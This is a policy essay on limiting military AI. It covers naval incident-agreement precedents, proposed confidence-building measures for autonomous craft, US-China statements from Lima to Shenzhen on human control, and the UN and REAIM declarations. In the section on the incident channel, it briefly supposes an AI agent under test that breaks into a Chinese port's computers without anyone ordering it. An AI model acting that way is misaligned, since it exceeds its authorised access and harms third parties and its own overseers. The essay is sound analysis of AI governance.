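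The agreement set rules for how ships should behave on the high seas, but it did not settle a dispute over where they were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

Other countries copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

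### AI measures on the naval model

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that confidence-building measures like these could help manage the risks of military AI. The paper by Horowitz and Scharre then discussed specific measures, with their drawbacks, as ideas to examine rather than recommendations.

A state might, for its own sake, never let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose the yearly probability of a surprise nuclear attack on the state is *a*. An automatic launch system would lower this to *b* by making retaliation more certain, but would have a yearly probability *f* of launching by mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, automation makes the state safer only when *a* − *b* > *f*.

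A state with missiles hidden at sea can already retaliate, so automating retaliation might reduce its yearly risk of nuclear attack only from 0.10% to 0.09%. Automation would then be worthwhile only if the system launched by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody could test it well enough to know that, partly because hardly any data on real nuclear attacks exist to train or test it on. But if a state's leaders feared a higher risk and thought automation would cut it from 1% to 0.5%, they could accept one mistaken launch in 200 years. These numbers are illustrative. Similar fear lay behind Perimeter, the Soviet system that could reportedly launch a retaliatory strike semi-automatically if the leadership was dead.

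Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) similarly argues that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. The limit is therefore likely to hold best between states whose forces could survive an attack. If one of them cheats, the other faces a greater risk of accidental war, but automating too would usually not make it safer. Horowitz and Scharre warn that losing the automatic option might give the leaders of a state without a secure force more reason to strike first or to fire on a false alarm.

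They also consider a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard recoverable uncrewed bombers and submarines. As far as they knew in 2021, no nuclear state deployed any, so these states would give up little by accepting the ban. But Russian officers had already raised the idea of such a bomber.

**An incidents agreement for autonomous craft** would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave when they meet a rival's forces. One candidate rule is that an autonomous craft never fires first. A government would want to keep this rule because it doesn't want its own drone to start a war it has not chosen. Horowitz and Scharre add that a rival can watch how a drone behaves even though it cannot read the drone's code.

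Writing the rule would be harder than agreeing on its purpose. A human captain can follow an order to defend the country's claims without starting a war, but software needs a definition of being fired upon that settles whether a collision, a warning shot or a jamming signal counts. The rule would also fail if obeying it put a side at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. Submarines that surfaced to comply exposed themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

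Militaries could use paint, lights or a radio signal to mark craft that are operating autonomously. A navy with a drone that automatically returns fire might want to mark it so that others keep their distance. But the same navy might put the mark on an ordinary drone as a bluff, or hide the mark in wartime. Even a mark used in good faith can mislead, because many systems switch between modes. In 2003 even the officer in charge of the Patriot batteries lost track of their mode, and a foreign crew would have much less information.

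Rivals could agree to keep autonomous systems out of a demilitarised zone or away from passenger air routes. Each would keep the rule because it wants to avoid an accidental clash there, and each could see an intruder. But states most need such zones in disputed territory, where a state that withdraws its drones may appear to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think such zones would work best where the states already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

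Horowitz and Scharre suggest that rivals share information about deployments of autonomous craft in disputed areas. Giving notice of tests would go a little further. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. A state testing a swarm of drones near a rival's coast would have good reason to give notice, because radar operators might otherwise mistake the swarm for a raid. Giving notice would help the rival's spies find the test, but a large test at sea is hard to hide anyway. The case for notice is much weaker when a state tests targeting software inside a building. The rival would not see the test, so it could not cause a false alarm, and the rival could not tell if the state had failed to announce it.

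Rivals could agree on shared standards for testing military AI. Militaries have a selfish reason to test their weapons properly, since they want them to work, but they may still cut corners if they fear that a rival will deploy first. A shared standard might ease that fear, although neither side could verify that the other was following it. Horowitz and Scharre also point out that better testing would make the rival's weapons more effective, and they leave open whether a reliable enemy weapon is worse than an accident-prone one. The answer probably depends on the weapon, since a faulty early-warning system endangers everyone, while a faulty anti-tank drone may mostly hurt the army using it.

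### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The record of US-China crisis communication is the main evidence against this approach. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from their American counterparts. The two militaries had signed an agreement to consult on maritime safety only three years earlier.

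Much the same happened in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China had also cut off contact deliberately. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China suspended the military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but then made little use of it.

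American planes fly near China's coast far more often than Chinese planes fly near America's. A channel that makes those flights safer also makes them easier to continue, so Beijing may want the Americans to worry about accidents, a logic Schelling would have recognised. If one side finds the danger useful, self-interest alone will not make it follow a rule against dangerous encounters.

Written rules also had disappointing results. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that air and naval incidents continued despite the 1998 agreement and a 2014 memorandum on safe behaviour. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. It later reported that such intercepts became less common after Biden and Xi met that November, which suggests politics influenced Chinese pilots more than the memorandum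 did.

Supporters of narrow limits can reply that a hotline is a poor test of their argument. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked mainly through rules that crews knew before they met, so a captain could stay clear of another ship without telephoning Moscow. Such rules can survive violence. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their Himalayan border in 2020, despite several confidence-building measures, but both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with earlier agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably reduced the number of deaths.

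The reply is persuasive about rules but not about the hotline, and AI measures would probably need both. The cases suggest some reasons why the Soviet-American arrangement did better. The Soviet and American navies operated worldwide and harassed each other, so each could expect the rules to reduce the harassment it faced, whereas the risks off China's coast are less evenly shared. Naval officers had a standing duty to exchange reports, while contact between the American and Chinese militaries has depended more on political permission. In 1980 the Americans showed their anger by skipping the social events but still attended the review, whereas in 2022 China cancelled maritime safety talks as a punishment, just when they were most useful.

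By that standard, the situation improved somewhat in 2026. Alvaro Smith, a US defence official, told an audience at the Chinese embassy in July that Washington was repairing a "once-broken" military channel and wanted it to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", according to *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they set topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings resemble the old naval reviews more than a hotline does, but they have not yet been through a new crisis.

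The crisis-communication memorandum has made less progress. The militaries had agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but by mid-November the talks were moving slowly, and this time the Americans were hesitating. Kommersant's *SCMP*, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, says China was keen to sign but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. Experts in the same report thought existing channels were suited to accidental collisions but inadequate for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

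AI adds problems that even a reliable hotline might not solve. Two autonomous craft could exchange fire before an officer picked up the telephone, so the rules would have to be programmed into them beforehand. The officer who answers must also be able to learn whether a drone did what its commanders wanted, which may be impossible while it is out of radio contact. Lawfare observes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of its user's intent. The AI-incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would therefore need people who are allowed to take the call and can check the system's records.

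## What the United States and China have agreed on military AI

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. Between 2024 and 2026 they issued one matching statement about nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. They also reached an understanding about human involvement in military action, which is known mainly from a television interview with the US Treasury secretary.

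To judge how firmly each of these binds the two governments, it helps to ask whether it is written down, whether both sides say it, which decisions it covers, what counts as human involvement, and how one side would know that the other had broken it. Diplomats can easily agree on a phrase like "human control" while their armies mean different things by it, and neither side may notice the difference until a war.

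### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior director of Biden's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American team. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

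The two governments issued separate summaries. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither summary contained a limit on any weapon. The planned second round stalled after Trump returned to office in early 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Asia Society blames the channel's collapse mainly on how the American side staffed it.

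Biden and Xi agreed on more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Afterwards, both governments published the commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both also said that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase so loose that any government could claim to follow it.

GZERO Media reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months and had been unwilling to make this declaration publicly. The Americans gave up less, because a memorandum Biden issued a month earlier already forbade using AI to get around existing launch procedures. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

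### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Four days after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI.

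American officials did discuss AI in interviews. Trump said on his way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Fudan University's analysis, this framing shifted the subject from military competition between the two states to a threat they share, such as criminals using AI to disrupt the financial system. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists could save many lives, but it would not require either military to change what it does.

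The U.S. and Chinese texts from Xi's visit to Washington in September are more alike. Both, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

The United States and China also disagree about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which stops short of adopting it. The difference could matter if the two countries negotiate a binding text. A lawyer could argue that "super intelligence" has the narrower meaning engineers give it, so a rule about it doesn't cover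 a drone that merely recognises tanks.

The incident channel had no start date when the two governments announced it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that they also had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. American officials might want to warn Beijing quickly that nobody ordered the intrusion. But they may not know that yet, and explaining how the agent got in would reveal something about what American models can do. An agreed list of incidents, with a minimum that each side must disclose, would make the first call easier.

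Trump has made clear he would disclose little. During the September visit, he said the United States led by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

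Three weeks before the summit, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had held no official AI talks for more than two years, despite a growing number of incidents involving advanced systems. After that gap, even a dialogue with no agreed limits was some progress.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the edges of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and before a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. The claim that they agreed on a rule for military AI comes from Bessent, who was at the table. He described it to CNBC the next day in three different ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

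1. Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision that a machine makes. The second covers only major actions but forbids autonomy in them, which seems stricter than requiring human involvement. The third covers only the launch of an operation and leaves open what machines may do afterwards. Bessent was speaking in an interview, so it would be unfair to read his words as treaty language, but no agreed wording is available to consult instead.

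The official Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". He does not mention weapons or military operations, and the account includes no reply from Trump on the subject. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Chinese account contains a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, but in Xinhua's English text only Xi calls for this.

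The American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times published its article, and VOA still knew of no written version of the understanding the following week. Trump did tell reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's (2026) Epoch Times article, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Frudd asked the White House for more information but had no answer by publication.

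Bessent's account is still some evidence of an understanding, since he heard the conversation and Xi's public remark is compatible with his version. Beijing may have left out the military part because it avoids discussing its forces in public, or because it considered the exchange too informal to record. But Bessent was presenting the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, and his listeners had no Chinese text to check his version against. If China later fielded a weapon that seemed to break the rule, it could truthfully say that it had never published such a promise.

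The table applies the five questions to each meeting.

| Meeting | Is it written? | Do both sides say it? | Which decisions? | What counts as involvement? | How would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries | They differ on what mattered | None | Not addressed | There was no limit to breach |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Yes, in matching words | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Human control", undefined | No agreed means |
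| Beijing, May 2026 | By China only | China officially, Americans in interviews | None, only talks | Not addressed | The talks would not happen |
| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with different names for AI | None, only talks and a channel | Not addressed | A missed round or an unanswered call |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Only Xi's general remark | Bessent on military action, Xi on AI in general | "Major military actions", undefined | "Involved", undefined | No agreed means |

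The two governments' most precise commitments have also required the least of them. Anyone could check whether the dialogue had met, but meeting did not restrict any weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity than the Lima statement, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

### A swarm with orders to attack a zone

Suppose a colonel sends 100 armed drones into an area ten kilometres square, with orders to destroy armoured vehicles for the next half hour. Each drone's software finds the vehicles and selects which to hit, and nobody approves the individual strikes. Is this allowed?

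If the rule is that a human must order the start of any major operation, the colonel has met it by giving the order. This version of the rule would permit almost anything, since someone decides to start even a heavily automated campaign.

The effect of a rule that humans must take part in every military decision a machine makes depends on what counts as a decision. The colonel chose the area, the time and the type of target, but she did not choose between two vehicles on a particular road, one of which might be a damaged tank whose crew was climbing out to surrender. The swarm breaks the rule if choosing between the vehicles counts as a decision, but not if it counts only as carrying out her order. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises much the same question, whether approving the whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each attack, and says that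 the American administration has not explained which it means.

The ban on autonomy in "major military actions" looks stricter. These drones are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, even if the colonel can call them back. The ban would still apply only if the attack were "major". A hundred drones attacking together might qualify, but an army could send ten groups of ten and call each attack minor.

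Whether the attack fits Xi's phrase, that AI must remain under human control, would probably depend on whether the colonel can stop it. China has used a narrow definition before. Its 2018 paper for the CCW listed several features of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that nobody can terminate them once they have started. A swarm that obeys a recall order would not fit that description, but it might if jamming cut the radio link. The same drones could therefore comply at the start of the half hour and not at the end.

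The United States and China could therefore both field this swarm and both say honestly that they had kept the Shenzhen understanding.

Human involvement can also be too slight to protect anyone. Suppose a program proposes 500 targets overnight and an officer approves them all in under an hour and a half, looking at each for ten seconds. All three of Bessent's versions allow this because a human was involved in every strike, although the officer may have caught none of the program's mistakes. Kitsch Liao's worry about commanders relying on machine recommendations applies more here than to the swarm. He told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that they should work these out before "paying a terrible price."

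A better text could settle these cases in a few lines. It might require a person to set the type of target, the area and the duration, and to be able to stop the attack, which would allow the colonel's swarm as long as the recall worked. Or it might require a person to approve each strike, which would forbid the swarm. The two governments may prefer to leave the choice open because both are building such drones and neither yet knows how much it will depend on them.

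### The nuclear pledge and the General Assembly vote

The Lima statement avoids some of these problems because the use of a nuclear weapon is a much clearer event than a "major military action". But it doesn't address how AI might shape the decision beforehand. Suppose warning software shows 40 incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation, and the president has six minutes to choose. If he gives the order, a human has controlled the decision in the sense the statement requires, even if the software was wrong and there were no missiles.

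An older pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers more of this process. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes the warning that reaches the president, and "executing" includes the steps between the order and the launch. The pledge does not forbid AI in either, and each government judges which actions are critical. It was also a promise among allies. China accepted only the narrower Lima wording two years later, and Russia joined neither pledge.

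On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

Three of those four had already promised human control, so that principle can hardly have been their whole objection. They more likely objected to the resolution's scope. It addressed the danger of putting AI into any part of command, control and communications, including sensors, data links and planning tools as well as the launch decision. The United States wants AI in some of these systems. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. A government with that policy can promise human control of the launch decision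 and still reject a resolution that treats AI in the rest of the network as a danger.

The choice of the General Assembly as the forum probably mattered too. Most of its members have no nuclear weapons, and many want to abolish them. The nuclear powers tend to resist texts in which that majority sets standards for their arsenals, even when the standards match their stated policy. They may fear that a resolution on AI will lead to later demands for inspection or disarmament. Russia had a further reason to vote no, since it had made no comparable promise and would have been accepting a new one.

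General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so voting yes would have created no legal duty. That makes the four votes more worrying for people who hoped to build on the nuclear pledges. The United States was willing to state the rule jointly with China, and with its allies, but not to have the wider UN membership take it further. This offers some comfort to supporters of narrow deals between rivals, because it suggests that the nuclear powers may agree among themselves to limits they would reject from other states.

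### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Earlier controls mainly restricted shipping chips to China, but a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same type of chip in a data centre abroad and use it over the internet. AsiaOne reports that the new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

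China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Their departments had helped draft the new curbs, according to The Straits Times.

The United States still lets China buy some chips. The best available under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, or roughly 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan University's analysis appeared later that month. A January regulation requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gives the American government a share of the revenue. Chinese officials worry that somebody could tamper with them on the way. In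 November Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China wanted to build its own chips.

Bessent told CNBC that the rule on military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In one sense he is right. A state can require an officer to approve a strike however many chips it owns, and it could keep that rule while doing everything it can to win the race in AI. Similarly, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, but Washington and Moscow still signed arms agreements.

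The chip rule makes the politics harder, though. Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable" test of whether each side is sincere about AI dialogue. That seems wrong as a test of military restraint, since a delivery of H200s would not show who approves targets in either army, but it fairly describes how the subject may look from Beijing. If American officials say in the same week that they must stay ahead, that Chinese models are dangerous and that both countries should accept limits, Chinese officials may suspect that the limits are another way of keeping China behind.

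The United States and China also disagree about how far behind China is. Trump estimated in September that it was at least a year behind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind", and Stanford's AI Index found that in March the best American model beat the best Chinese one by 2.7% on a popular ranking. A government that thinks it is catching up has less reason to accept a limit now, particularly on a technology that its rival is trying to deny it.

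### What the statements are worth

The case for statements like these is that they require little of either government and each can make the next one easier. An American official who wants a more detailed nuclear rule can now start from words that Xi approved in Lima. The statements also justify regular meetings. Analysts told CBS News that the September steps brought no breakthrough but mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

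Some Chinese specialists want to use the dialogue for modest practical work. One of them, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends exercises on AI risks, exchanges on how to test AI for safety, and a dialogue on terminology. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The dialogue on terminology may be the most useful of her proposals, as the swarm example shows. Officers from both countries could work through similar cases to find out where they disagree, without revealing secrets or giving up weapons.

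Critics reply that the statements let leaders take credit for restraint that nobody has to exercise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work, and Centrum.cz notes that neither has published rules or a way to check compliance. This criticism is strongest for Shenzhen. The Lima statement can't be checked either, but it needs less checking because the decision to launch nuclear weapons is closer to a stag hunt, in which neither side gains by defecting if the other cooperates. A state that kept a human involved in every drone strike, by contrast, would want some evidence that its rival was doing the same.

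Understandings between leaders are also fragile. The Geneva channel had official delegations on both sides but did not outlast one American election. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has about two years left in office. A successor might not know exactly what Trump's Treasury secretary said on television, or feel bound by it.

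The armed forces are probably best placed to turn the understanding into instructions, and contacts between the two militaries have been growing separately. Besides the maritime safety talks in Shanghai, defence officials met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These groups could also discuss whether an uncrewed craft may fire without human approval, a question on which a finance minister has little expertise.

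Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs and the trade truce still unsettled. They have also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which could include a sentence on military AI. If both governments published the same sentence, as they did after Lima, that would at least show that China accepts the rule. The two governments would still have to decide what the rule allows a military commander to do with drones.

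## The view that existing law and voluntary rules are enough

Humanitarian law already restricts how commanders may use drone swarms, whether or not Trump and Xi ever write down their understanding. The United States has made this point for years in resisting new treaty duties, and Russia and Israel have argued similarly. They think states should apply existing law and see how the technology develops before banning any of it. The United States also used to promote shared voluntary rules for states.

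### The case against new duties

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to people. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual therefore concludes that a weapon doesn't need to make legal judgments, as long as the person using it does. Before sending drones into a town, a colonel must consider whether the drones can tell tanks from buses there. If she knows they can't, the attack is already unlawful, so a new treaty would add little.

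States can also apply the law before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are members. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

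Reviewers check whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the last answer may depend on where soldiers use it. Suppose a drone recognises 98% of the tanks it meets but also mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 50 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would hit 49 tanks and probably no civilian vehicles. In a town with the same number of tanks but 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would also hit about 20 civilian vehicles, so almost three in ten of its strikes would be mistakes. A reviewer could approve the drone for the desert and forbid its use in the town, whereas a ban would prevent the army from using it in either place.

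The United States also argues that autonomy can save civilians. In a 2018 paper for the CCW on the humanitarian benefits of the technology, it pointed to munitions that disarm themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby. It added that machines could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. A robot can wait until somebody shoots at it, even at a checkpoint where a frightened soldier might shoot first.

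Precision doesn't save lives if armies use it to attack much more often. Suppose 100 strikes would have killed 40 civilians, and better software halves the number of deaths per strike. The same 100 strikes would then kill 20. But if the software also finds targets faster and the army carries out 300 strikes, 60 civilians die. Each strike might still be lawful, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately.

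Opponents also worry about the timing of a ban. A loosely drafted treaty against weapons that select their own targets could outlaw the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, though these guns rarely endanger civilians. A ban would also restrain only the governments that obey it, since a country with independent courts and a free press would probably have to comply, while a secretive rival could keep the software it had promised to delete.

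The last objection also applies to voluntary rules, because a government willing to break a treaty would hardly keep a voluntary promise. The objection is stronger if it is about how much a state risks by complying. A state that follows the voluntary rules gives up no weapons, so it loses little if its rival ignores them, though rules that require so little may also save few lives.

Legal reviews also have weaknesses. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, so China and the United States can't rely on them to learn what each other's drones will do. A review may also go out of date when engineers update the software. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets counts as either a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". If it doesn't, Article 36 doesn't cover what is probably the most common military use of AI.

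### The American declaration

In February 2023 the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. After consulting other governments, it opened a revised version for endorsement that November.

The final text contains ten measures. Governments should keep their military AI within the law through steps such as legal reviews, and senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons. Engineers should give each system a well-defined purpose, test it throughout its life and leave records that defence staff can audit. Users need enough training to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Militaries should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible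 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the preamble, under which AI in military operations should stay "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

None of the ten measures forbids a weapon. Several depend on the word "appropriate", so each government decides how much care or oversight is enough. The February version included a more definite limit, which called for human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions and used the same words as the United States, Britain and France had in 2022. Leaving it out of the November version probably made the text easier for other states to sign, but it also removed the measure that would have mattered most between nuclear rivals.

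The first 31 countries to endorse the US declaration on military use of AI did not include China, Russia, Israel or Ukraine, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. The article suggests that China and Russia objected less to the declaration's substance than to who had written it, and that Israel and Ukraine stayed out because they were already using AI in war. By March 2024, when officials from 60 countries met in Washington to discuss the declaration, 54 states had endorsed it. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the officials planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

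It is unclear how much the declaration still matters to the United States, which wrote it. The Trump administration does not seem to have renounced it, but there is little public sign that the administration has promoted it or continued the working groups. Because the declaration is a political commitment and not a treaty, a government can let it lapse without announcing anything.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

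The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produced texts that are not legally binding. The figures below come mainly from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
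| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The Call to Action had the broadest political support of these texts and was probably the vaguest. It affirmed that people remain responsible for decisions involving military AI and invited states to develop national policies. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a reprint of a Reuters story, does not count China among the states that joined either early text, but Reuters reported in 2023 that China had joined the first.

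The Blueprint for Action, issued in Seoul, included the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions that the United States had dropped from its own declaration. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, while China attended the summit but did not sign.

In A Coruña, Spain, the governments tried to put the principles in the earlier texts into practice, an aim REAIM (2026) describes as "operationalization". According to Dawn, the 20 principles in the Pathways to Action affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, rigorous testing and training. They also encourage states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

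Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the text that day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is at war. Ukraine's signature suggests that the principles do not stop a country from fighting with AI-equipped drones. That might reassure other governments, but it will disappoint anyone hoping for strict limits.

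Delegates gave political reasons for the low number of signatories. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some countries hesitated to sign because they were unsure about future relations between the United States and Europe. RSIS mentions the fear that the United States might annex Greenland. China's reasons are less clear. Its statement, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, called for the United Nations to play "its due role" and for rules based on broad consensus. A summit led by American allies may not fit that policy well, though this did not stop China from signing in 2023.

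The summit also passed over three of the five main recommendations from its own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks the omission of the nuclear agreement was predictable, since no nuclear-armed state had supported the 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command.

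### The General Assembly votes

The Netherlands and South Korea took the same agenda to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Their first resolution, in 2024, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for the resolution, while Russia and North Korea voted against it.

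A year later, the full Assembly approved a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China neither opposed it nor abstained.

The second resolution set up only informal talks in Geneva to discuss the views the secretary-general had collected, and created no rules for armies. But the American government feared it would lead towards a global governance regime for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

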